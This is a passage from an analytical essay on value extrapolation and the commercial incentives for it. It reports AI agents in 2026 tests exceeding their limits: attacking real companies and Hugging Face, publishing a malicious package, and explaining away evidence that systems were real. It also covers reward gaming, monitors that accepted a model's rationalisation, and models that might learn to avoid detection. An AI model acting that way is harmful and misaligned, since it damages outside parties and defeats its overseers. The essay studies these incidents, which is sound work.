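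Human error also contributed. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better supervision might have stopped the agents sooner, but weak supervision doesn't explain why some of them joined the attack and others refused.

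### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to the news from OpenAI. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but people had mistakenly left a connection open and had set no limits on where the model could look.

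On 30 July, Anthropic judged that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had arguably been reasonable to believe what they were told. It revised this judgment in a later, fuller assessment, conceding that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that seemed to justify continuing. The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic has not yet studied as closely.

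Claude Opus 4.7 made the clearest misreading in these cases by treating access as permission. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable from the exercise's network and its name matched the fictional target's.

An internal research model made more of a factual mistake. The test automatically shut down the model's target machine, and the model went looking for it elsewhere. It reached the internet, reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether it was real, decided it was a complete replica, and attacked outsiders' computers. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped.

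Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", so it understood the limit well enough, but it kept concluding that the internet was simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to be a sign of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

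To find out what was driving the models, the researchers changed parts of these records and let the models continue from there.

| Model | Change | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Went ahead much less often |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped every time |
| Research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Gave up every time, soon after losing its target |
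| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it had reached the public internet | Never uploaded the package as planned, but looked for a simulated way in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

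The result for Opus 4.7 supports the view that it had misread its authorisation, because a model that did not care about authorisation would have had no reason to respond to the clues. Even so, a careful person would have checked the assumption, which Opus 4.7 almost never did.

The research model may have stopped by chance. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models.

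The experiments give mixed evidence on whether Mythos 5 disregarded the risk of harming real systems. Extra evidence just before it committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence, which looks like disregard. However, it abandoned the original plan once the researchers left no room for doubt, so it was not simply indifferent. It seems to have needed some uncertainty to continue, and to have interpreted the evidence in a way that preserved that uncertainty.

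Human error can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct either. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the model had also taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

Cases like this are a problem for Armstrong's proposal because his mechanism would extend a goal in response to evidence that the old features no longer fit, and Mythos 5 explained such evidence away. A good method for extending values would not have helped unless the model had first treated its situation as changed. Noticing such changes is the first stage of Armstrong's programme, but he treats it mainly as a matter of skill. Mythos 5 could recognize the change when it assessed the evidence in isolation, but failed to do so when the evidence got in the way of its task.

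Of the three Anthropic incidents studied in depth, one is a fairly clear misreading of authorisation, one is mostly a factual mistake, and one remains undecided. Human error contributed to all three.

### What the incidents cost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The company reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount.

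The Hugging Face attack was only one reason for this. OpenAI had also found that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and it told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. It is therefore unclear how much of the delay came from the agents' misconduct and how much from their growing abilities.

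Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes earlier measures. In February the company discarded three days of training on one model because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The company took these earlier measures before it discovered the July incidents, so its work included prevention as well as repair.

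### Restricting agents and improving their judgement

Most of the remedies restrict agents or increase monitoring. Both companies strengthened the isolation of their test environments and added monitors that can stop an agent while it works. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These measures would limit the damage when an agent extends the concept of "authorised" badly, but they don't make the agent better at extending it.

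Monitors can also repeat an agent's mistakes. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

Clearer instructions also help. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the old wording is false and may mislead the model, but the new instruction still applies. This is sensible, but it means people work out in advance how the limit applies, which leaves less for the agent to work out. OpenAI similarly found that its standard product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym tests, with no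 change to the model.

Some of the new training comes closer to value extrapolation. OpenAI is rewarding agents for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. It is also teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their permissions when they find new tools or exposed passwords. An agent that generalised from this training would be better at what Armstrong wants from the first stage of his programme. But developers chose these situations because agents had already failed in them, much as the CoinRun experimenters moved the coin once they knew its position mattered.

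The early results were good. OpenAI built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI designed these tests around an incident it had just studied, so they are weaker evidence about situations it has not foreseen.

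Anthropic's newer models also did better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Both did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm real systems. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. This is modest evidence that such training improves judgement beyond the cases it covers.

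### What nobody has counted

The best-documented incidents come from tests and internal research rather than customers' everyday use. The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were told to attack something, lacked the usual safeguards, and in some cases had no legitimate way to succeed. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible, but its earlier testing had not predicted these incidents.

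Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood could investigate in the Hugging Face case. It also had the legal right to block any conclusions in METR's report on Sol that depended on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review changed none of the report's conclusions. A company's account can also reverse within weeks, as Anthropic's did, even when the company publishes evidence against its own models.

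A fall in the number of incidents would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models show much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

We also don't know how often agents get such decisions right. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four it had disclosed, but most of those transcripts probably never required a model to decide what an unclear limit meant. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack on Hugging Face. Some refused on ethical grounds, but others may have been working on other tasks.

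The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst. A log of failures would make it easier to tell whether an agent misread a limit or disregarded it. To measure how well agents extend a concept such as "authorised", companies would also have to record cases where an agent reached an unclear limit and stopped, asked, or correctly went ahead.

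## Whether commercial incentives would solve value extrapolation

Customers informally keep track of an agent's mistakes. A shop owner whose agent refunds the wrong orders will remember it, complain, and perhaps cancel her subscription. People who expect the market to supply value extrapolation are relying on customers to react this way.

### The case for leaving it to the market

An agent is more valuable when its buyer can hand over more work without checking it, but no buyer can write instructions for every case. Buyers will therefore pay extra for an agent that does what they meant in cases they forgot to mention, and companies that sell such agents will take customers from companies that don't. Engineers will fix the failures that customers complain about, and their fixes will have to become more general as agents take on longer and more unusual jobs. If this is right, companies will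 develop value extrapolation for commercial reasons, much as carmakers developed reliable engines, even if nobody involved is worried about the fate of humanity.

Armstrong's claim that a lack of trust holds back delegation to AI would explain where the demand for value extrapolation comes from. He points to jobs that an AI would usually do correctly, but that people don't give it because a few bad decisions would be very damaging. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an agent saves a company $4 on every invoice it pays, but misreads the company's wishes once in 1,000 invoices, at a cost of $10,000. The average loss is $10 per invoice, so the company keeps its clerks. Halving the error rate isn't enough, because the average loss is still $5. At one error in 5,000 it falls to $2, and a company with a million invoices a year gains $2 million. A seller who got past the break-even point might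 find a large market.

It is hard to say how large this commercial incentive is. In February 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. But he was announcing money for alignment research, which gave him a reason to say so, and people also distrust AI because it leaks private data or makes things up. Firms' purchases would be better evidence. If firms paid more for the same agent once its seller had shown that it stops when its limits are unclear, that would directly support Armstrong.

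Companies already pay for some alignment research. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund that Narayan was promoting at £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. But OpenAI gave this money to a shared programme, which is what we would expect if the research were useful to everybody and no single company could make much money from it.

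Armstrong and the other founders of Aligned AI thought in 2022 that companies would buy alignment even without regulation. When a reader of their Q&A, *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, asked why, they compared their planned product to the software that engineers use to design bridges. Engineers buy that software to keep their bridges from collapsing, they argued, and companies would similarly want to avoid paying for settlements and public relations when an AI goes wrong.

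Optimists can also point out that companies release one AI model after another and can improve their safeguards each time. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, said alignment is easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks progress has been too smooth for one new model to give anyone a decisive advantage.

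### Mistakes that customers don't see

Engineers can learn from a mistake only if somebody notices it. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to find reliable tenants, and it rejects everyone with a gap in their work history. The landlord gets tenants who pay on time and renews the subscription. Some of the rejected applicants had been ill or looking after a child, and they never find out why they didn't get the flat.

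A hypothetical example shows how this affects what a company buys. The company's agents wrongly extend 2,000 instructions a year. Customers notice 1,900 of these mistakes, each costing the company $500 in refunds and lost business. Customers don't notice the other 100, which each do $100,000 of harm to other people. The company bears 5% of that harm, perhaps because victims occasionally work out what happened and sue.

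| | Mistakes customers notice | Mistakes they don't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 1,900 | 100 |
| Cost to the company of each | $500 | $5,000 |
| Value to the company of halving them | $475,000 | $250,000 |
| Harm to other people that halving them prevents | none | $5 million |

If halving either kind of mistake costs $400,000, the company will halve the first kind and save a net $75,000. It won't halve the second, although doing so would prevent $5 million of harm for the same price. It could then truthfully advertise that its agents made 47.5% fewer mistakes, even though the total cost of those mistakes, to itself and everyone else, had fallen by only about 4%. The company would profit from halving the second kind only if it bore more than 8% of the harm, because 8% of $5 million is $400,000.

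The example assumes that the two repairs are separate. If Armstrong is right that value extrapolation is a single ability, one general repair might halve both kinds of mistake. That would be worth $725,000 to the company, so it would pay $400,000 for the repair, and the public would get most of the benefit for free. This is the optimists' best hope, but it depends on the price. If the general repair cost $700,000 and the narrow one still cost $400,000, the company would net $25,000 from the general repair and $75,000 from the narrow one, so it would pick the narrow one unless it bore more than 6% of the harm.

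Buyers may not be able to tell the two repairs apart, either. In 2022 a commenter asked Armstrong how he would know he had solved value extrapolation. Armstrong answered that he would have to know the algorithm's inner workings and prove theorems about it, and could not rely on its behaviour alone. Few customers can do that. A seller whose agent handles only the common cases can make the same promises at a lower price, so a seller who has done the harder work may struggle to charge for it.

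### Cheaper ways to keep customers happy

A company can reduce complaints without a theory of concepts. It can sell an agent that handles only refunds, so that few strange cases arise. It can have a person approve any payment over $200. Or it can add the 50 situations behind most of the complaints to the training data, as a developer would add levels with the coin in a new place. None of these makes the agent better at extending an instruction to a case that nobody has thought of.

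Human checks can also fail. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona away from a crosswalk. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, blames training data in which pedestrians only used crosswalks. US accident investigators reported instead that the system's design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. On both accounts, the car failed to extend the concept "pedestrian" to a person outside a crosswalk. Uber had put a safety driver in the car for such cases, but she was looking at her phone.

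A newer idea is to bring in a person only when the AI needs one. Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google researchers founded in 2026, plans a "judge" that might consult a human when its AI component is unsure, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. This would be much cheaper than having people check everything. But it relies on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and a model that has learned a shortcut is often confident in its mistakes.

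Substitutes for value extrapolation, such as human approval and narrow agents, become less useful as customers delegate more. A person can approve ten payments a day but not ten thousand, and a narrow agent can't run a department. So the demand for value extrapolation should grow. But it will grow fastest for preventing mistakes that customers see, and the substitutes may keep customers satisfied for years while agents spread into work that affects other people.

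### Races, disasters and unpleasant customers

Competition can also make a company skip a repair it would otherwise buy. In the invented example, suppose the first repair takes two weeks and the company loses $50,000 of sales to a rival for each week of delay. Including the lost sales, the repair now costs $500,000 and saves only $475,000, so the company releases its agent unrepaired. If every company had to wait the same two weeks, the sales would not go to a rival, and the repair would be worth buying again.

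Some researchers at the leading laboratories think they are in a race like this. NDTV Profit reported in August 2026 that some at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI said commercial pressures were outweighing safety concerns, and that more than 1,100 researchers at top laboratories had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development. The signatories are not a random sample, but they work at the companies that would have to build value extrapolation, and they do not seem to expect competition to ensure safety.

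A very large disaster would cost more than most companies could pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has $50 million in assets and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose no more than $50 million, so its expected loss is $50,000 a year. Halving the risk is therefore worth $5 million a year to the public and $25,000 to the company, even if the law makes the company liable for all the damage. If a disaster killed most people, no court would be left to enforce that liability.

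Some buyers' wishes conflict with other people's. A debt collector might like an agent that works out which letters will frighten people into paying debts they don't owe. An agent that extended the collector's wishes well would be worse for everyone else. Armstrong's pre-aligned AI would refuse, as it refuses the phisher, and the collector would look for another supplier. Respectable companies might pay more for an agent that won't break the law on their behalf, so the market does reward some decency, but not towards people the law doesn't protect.

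When asked in 2022 whose way of extending values he would use, Armstrong said the aim was to find a solution acceptable to one given human, and that the company would then generalise from it. The first step is more or less what a customer pays for, but no customer has an obvious reason to pay for the generalisation.

### Liability, audits and insurance

Governments can raise the share of harm that a company bears. In the invented example, that share only has to rise from 5% to a little over 8% to change what the company does, so even an imperfect law could be enough.

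Liability does this most directly. A revised EU directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim from the maker of a defective product for injury, property damage or the loss of private data without proving carelessness. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court may consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning. If the technology is too complicated for the victim to explain, the court may presume that the product is defective.

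The directive has gaps where value extrapolation is hardest. Makers are generally not liable for a defect that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed, and a company whose agent failed in a truly new kind of situation would surely try that defence. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so the landlord's rejected applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI under national fault rules, but dropped it in 2025.

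American liability law varies by state, and courts are still working out whether an AI system counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's death. The parties later settled, so no appeal court ruled on the case. American courts also usually refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

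Audits help with harm that would otherwise go undetected. Suppose the company in the example bears 5% of the harm because victims detect it in five cases out of 100, and the company pays for those in full. An auditor who uncovered another five cases would raise the company's share to 10%, and the second repair would then be worth $500,000 to it. Courts could get the same result without an auditor by doubling the damages in the cases victims detect.

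However, an auditor who checked a sample of the landlord's tenants would miss the harm, because it was done to people who never became tenants. The auditor would need a record of the agent's rejections and its reasons for them, and companies have little reason to keep a record that could be used against them in a lawsuit. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors also tend to get lenient ones.

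California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, though the reports could help victims and insurers. The law concerns catastrophes, so a hundred mistakes that cost $100,000 each would fall well below its threshold.

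Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for damage that a company couldn't pay for. If the company with $50 million had to buy $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $1 million a year. Halving the risk would save the company $500,000, enough to justify a $400,000 repair. American law already requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if any plant has an accident.

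The insurer must be able to tell that the risk has halved. Insurers judge risk from past claims, and nobody has claims data on agents that extended the concept of "human suffering" badly to a new kind of mind. An insurer who can't measure the difference will charge careful and careless companies the same, which removes the incentive to be careful. Some insurers have stayed out of this market altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

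These measures would work best for harm that can eventually be traced to an agent and valued in money. They could well lead companies to build agents that treat strangers better in fairly ordinary situations. They would help much less with Armstrong's harder cases, because a judge can't award damages to a copied mind without knowing whether it can suffer.

### Why Armstrong still wants a company

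Armstrong does not expect ordinary competition to produce explicit value generalisation, because he doubts that scaling and patching will ever lead to it. He also doesn't trust academic publication, saying that companies either ignore alignment papers or use only the parts that make AI more capable.

He therefore prefers to sell the ability himself. In *Value generalisation theory of change* he claims that if value generalisation turns out to be revolutionary but also increases capabilities dangerously, a company "weakly dominates" a research programme, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

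Armstrong's first reason is secrecy. Whoever solved the problem would have a technology that people need for alignment but could also misuse, with no way to separate the two uses. A company can keep such research private. It can sell or license the technology to a trustworthy body, perhaps an international laboratory like CERN, or attach conditions when selling to a body it trusts only partly. He also wants the first AIs with strong generalisation to be aligned, and the early income from them to go to people who care about safety.

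Outsiders could normally check an academic group's work, and the safety community would trust the group more. Armstrong says much of this advantage disappears because nobody could publish dangerous results anyway. But some of it would remain, so his argument doesn't establish dominance. Outside checking is particularly important in this kind of research because a method might pass every test its inventors thought of and still fail on a new one.

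Patents are also a poor way to keep a secret. Armstrong mentions patent protection as one way for a company to conceal its research, but patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. Rivals in countries where the company has no patent could then use the method freely. The company could keep the method as a trade secret instead, but it would lose that secrecy if an employee took the method elsewhere.

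Other alignment researchers have chosen to start a nonprofit. In June 2026, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus announced Sequent, which hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They plan several lines of research, any of which could fail. A nonprofit can take that risk more easily than a company whose investors want a product.

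*There should be more alignment driven startups*, a post from a software consultancy, makes a broader case for the commercial route. It predicts that buyers will eventually want reliable and aligned AI most, and recommends that founders choose a small problem and judge their progress by customers' reactions. This is sensible advice for mistakes that customers can see, but when they can't see the mistakes, their satisfaction would lead founders to think they had finished when they had barely started. The post takes seriously the worry that customer-focused companies will develop methods that suit present models and fail on stronger ones. It answers that somebody would probably detect the failure, which would be more convincing evidence than theory.

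### The objection about capabilities

Armstrong accepts that the research would make AI more capable, and his answer is to do it early. The consultancy is less concerned, arguing in its post that so many more people work on capabilities than on alignment that a few safety startups would add a negligible amount. It also cites its own survey of more than 100 alignment researchers with grants, in which about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of also advancing capabilities.

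Armstrong can't easily give the same answer, that the capability gain is negligible. He thinks value generalisation would give AI an ability that current models lack, and the case for secrecy rests on that ability being dangerous. If the gain were negligible, he would have no need to hide it, and customers would have less reason to pay for it. The survey doesn't help him much either, because a researcher could accept some probability of a small advance and still object to a project whose founder expects a large one.

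A company also faces pressure to sell. A research group that found a dangerous result could stop with some disappointment, but stopping would be harder for a company with staff to pay and investors waiting. Armstrong devotes a good part of his plan to this problem.

### An ethics board and a way out

He would give the company an independent AI ethics board with the power to block any use of its technology. The board, rather than the company, would own the intellectual property. If the managers wanted to release something the board considered dangerous, they would have no legal right to it.

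Armstrong calls this a solution "in the formal sense, which means that it doesn't really solve it". He would also look for staff, managers and investors who care about AI safety, but those investors would still expect a profit. The founders will have to choose between safety and profit when the board seems fussy, they have worked for years, and they sincerely believe that the product would do a lot of good. The choice will never be as plain as whether to kill everyone for an extra $10,000. Armstrong doesn't expect to be immune to this pressure himself.

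Armstrong also sees a warning in what happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Even if a board owns the patents, it can't own what the employees know. Armstrong concludes that the board's power is only theoretical if employees can easily continue the work at a partner organisation.

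Armstrong's most original suggestion is a "pivot to immediate profit". During its research, the company will have rejected many ideas that were not much use for alignment but might sell. If the board judged the main research too dangerous, it would remove that research from the company and let the company make money from the rejected ideas, after checking those too. Blocking the research would then no longer ruin everyone who worked there. He thinks the pivot might even be more profitable on average than the long-term research.

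A pivot might relieve the pressure at first. Suppose the main research has a 5% chance of being worth $200 million, and the company's rejected ideas would reliably bring in $15 million. The research is worth $10 million on average, so investors would welcome a pivot. But if the work goes well and the chance rises to 50%, the research is worth $100 million, and the board would be asking investors to give up $85 million. A pivot therefore relieves the pressure least when the research is closest to working, which is also when the board is most likely to want to stop it. These numbers are invented too, and a real company's rejected ideas may be worth nothing.

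A commenter on the startup post proposed another safeguard, that any company with a purpose should register as a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, the directors of such a company must weigh its stated purpose and the interests of people it materially affects against returns to shareholders. This duty would protect directors who turned down a dangerous sale, but it would protect the people affected less, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

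### Aligned AI

Armstrong has already tried the commercial route once, with Aligned AI. The company was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to the British government's register (Companies House, *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*). It launched publicly in February 2022. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation, but British law has no such type of company, and the register lists it as an ordinary private limited company. Its founders could have written a public purpose into its articles of association, but the register's overview doesn't show whether they did.

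Gorman, who became chief executive of Aligned AI, explained in 2022 why it wasn't a charity. She used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AIs that people were building. When he said that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would put it in, she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" She also hoped to recruit talented people who would otherwise take highly paid jobs and donate part of their salaries.

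The founders planned to sell alignment as a service for limited AIs, so that it would be in use across the industry before anyone built a much more powerful system. They expected companies to want algorithms that don't immediately misbehave in new situations and that ask for guidance when something is ambiguous.

Several early readers had doubts about this. One asked what it would cost to align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and Armstrong told him to contact Gorman. Another worried that immediate deployment problems would distract the company from those specific to very advanced AI. A third thought customers would need a lot of persuading to buy a new service and suggested bundling it with things they already wanted, such as help with bias and privacy, an idea the founders liked.

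Another reader objected that developers could not review everything an AI met after its release, or understand all the concepts it formed. He imagined an AI trained on a room empty except for a chessboard and then let out into the world. Armstrong replied that an AI which knew how easily values go wrong would behave much more cautiously. The reader asked how long it was supposed to wait. An agent that waits too long is safe but hard to sell, so the company would have had to find a level of caution that customers accepted.

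Aligned AI's products mostly dealt with problems that customers already recognised. Silicon Canals' *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, which includes the company's description of itself, mentions an open-source program from 2022 that screened prompts for jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. EquitAI made language models produce text without gender bias, and faAIr measured and ranked the bias of different models. The two won a prize at the CogX technology festival in September 2023. EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* also names ClassifAI and says the company was funded by bootstrapping and by angel investors, who put their own money into young companies.

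ACE, its method for concept extrapolation, was closer to the original purpose. Gorman hoped to use it in robots and in moderating online forums. For example, a robot that had learned to pick up one cup in a simulator might be able to pick up different cups in different lighting. Kahn reported that a patent was pending and that Armstrong wanted ACE to find the right goal at the first unfamiliar example, instead of needing about 50.

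In August 2023 Gorman said Aligned AI had "more inbound sales inquiries than we can service", as Lev-Ram (2023) reports in *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up*. If so, there was some demand, but inquiries don't always lead to sales, and she didn't say what the callers wanted to buy. By September the company had raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million, so they had bought roughly 3% of it for enough money to pay perhaps five engineers for a year. Sampura, the nonprofit, had raised $6.5 million by August 2026, which at least shows that safety work doesn't have to be commercial to attract money.

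Aligned AI's early history fits the argument about incentives fairly well. It was a small firm with an ambitious aim, but it sold, or tried to sell, tools to address bias and jailbreaks, because buyers could see those problems. This history doesn't show that value extrapolation can't make money, because the company had very little capital, language models transformed its market within a year of its launch, and most startups fail or stay small whatever they sell.

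Companies House listed the company as active in 2024, with its 2023 accounts due that September. Armstrong and Gorman published a post together in early 2025, and a fuller account of ACE appeared the same year. None of this shows whether the company is still trading in October 2026, how much it ever earned, or whether any customer used ACE in a product. In his August 2026 posts, Armstrong mentions the research he did there, says he is leaning towards a commercial venture, and asks for people, advice and funding for it.
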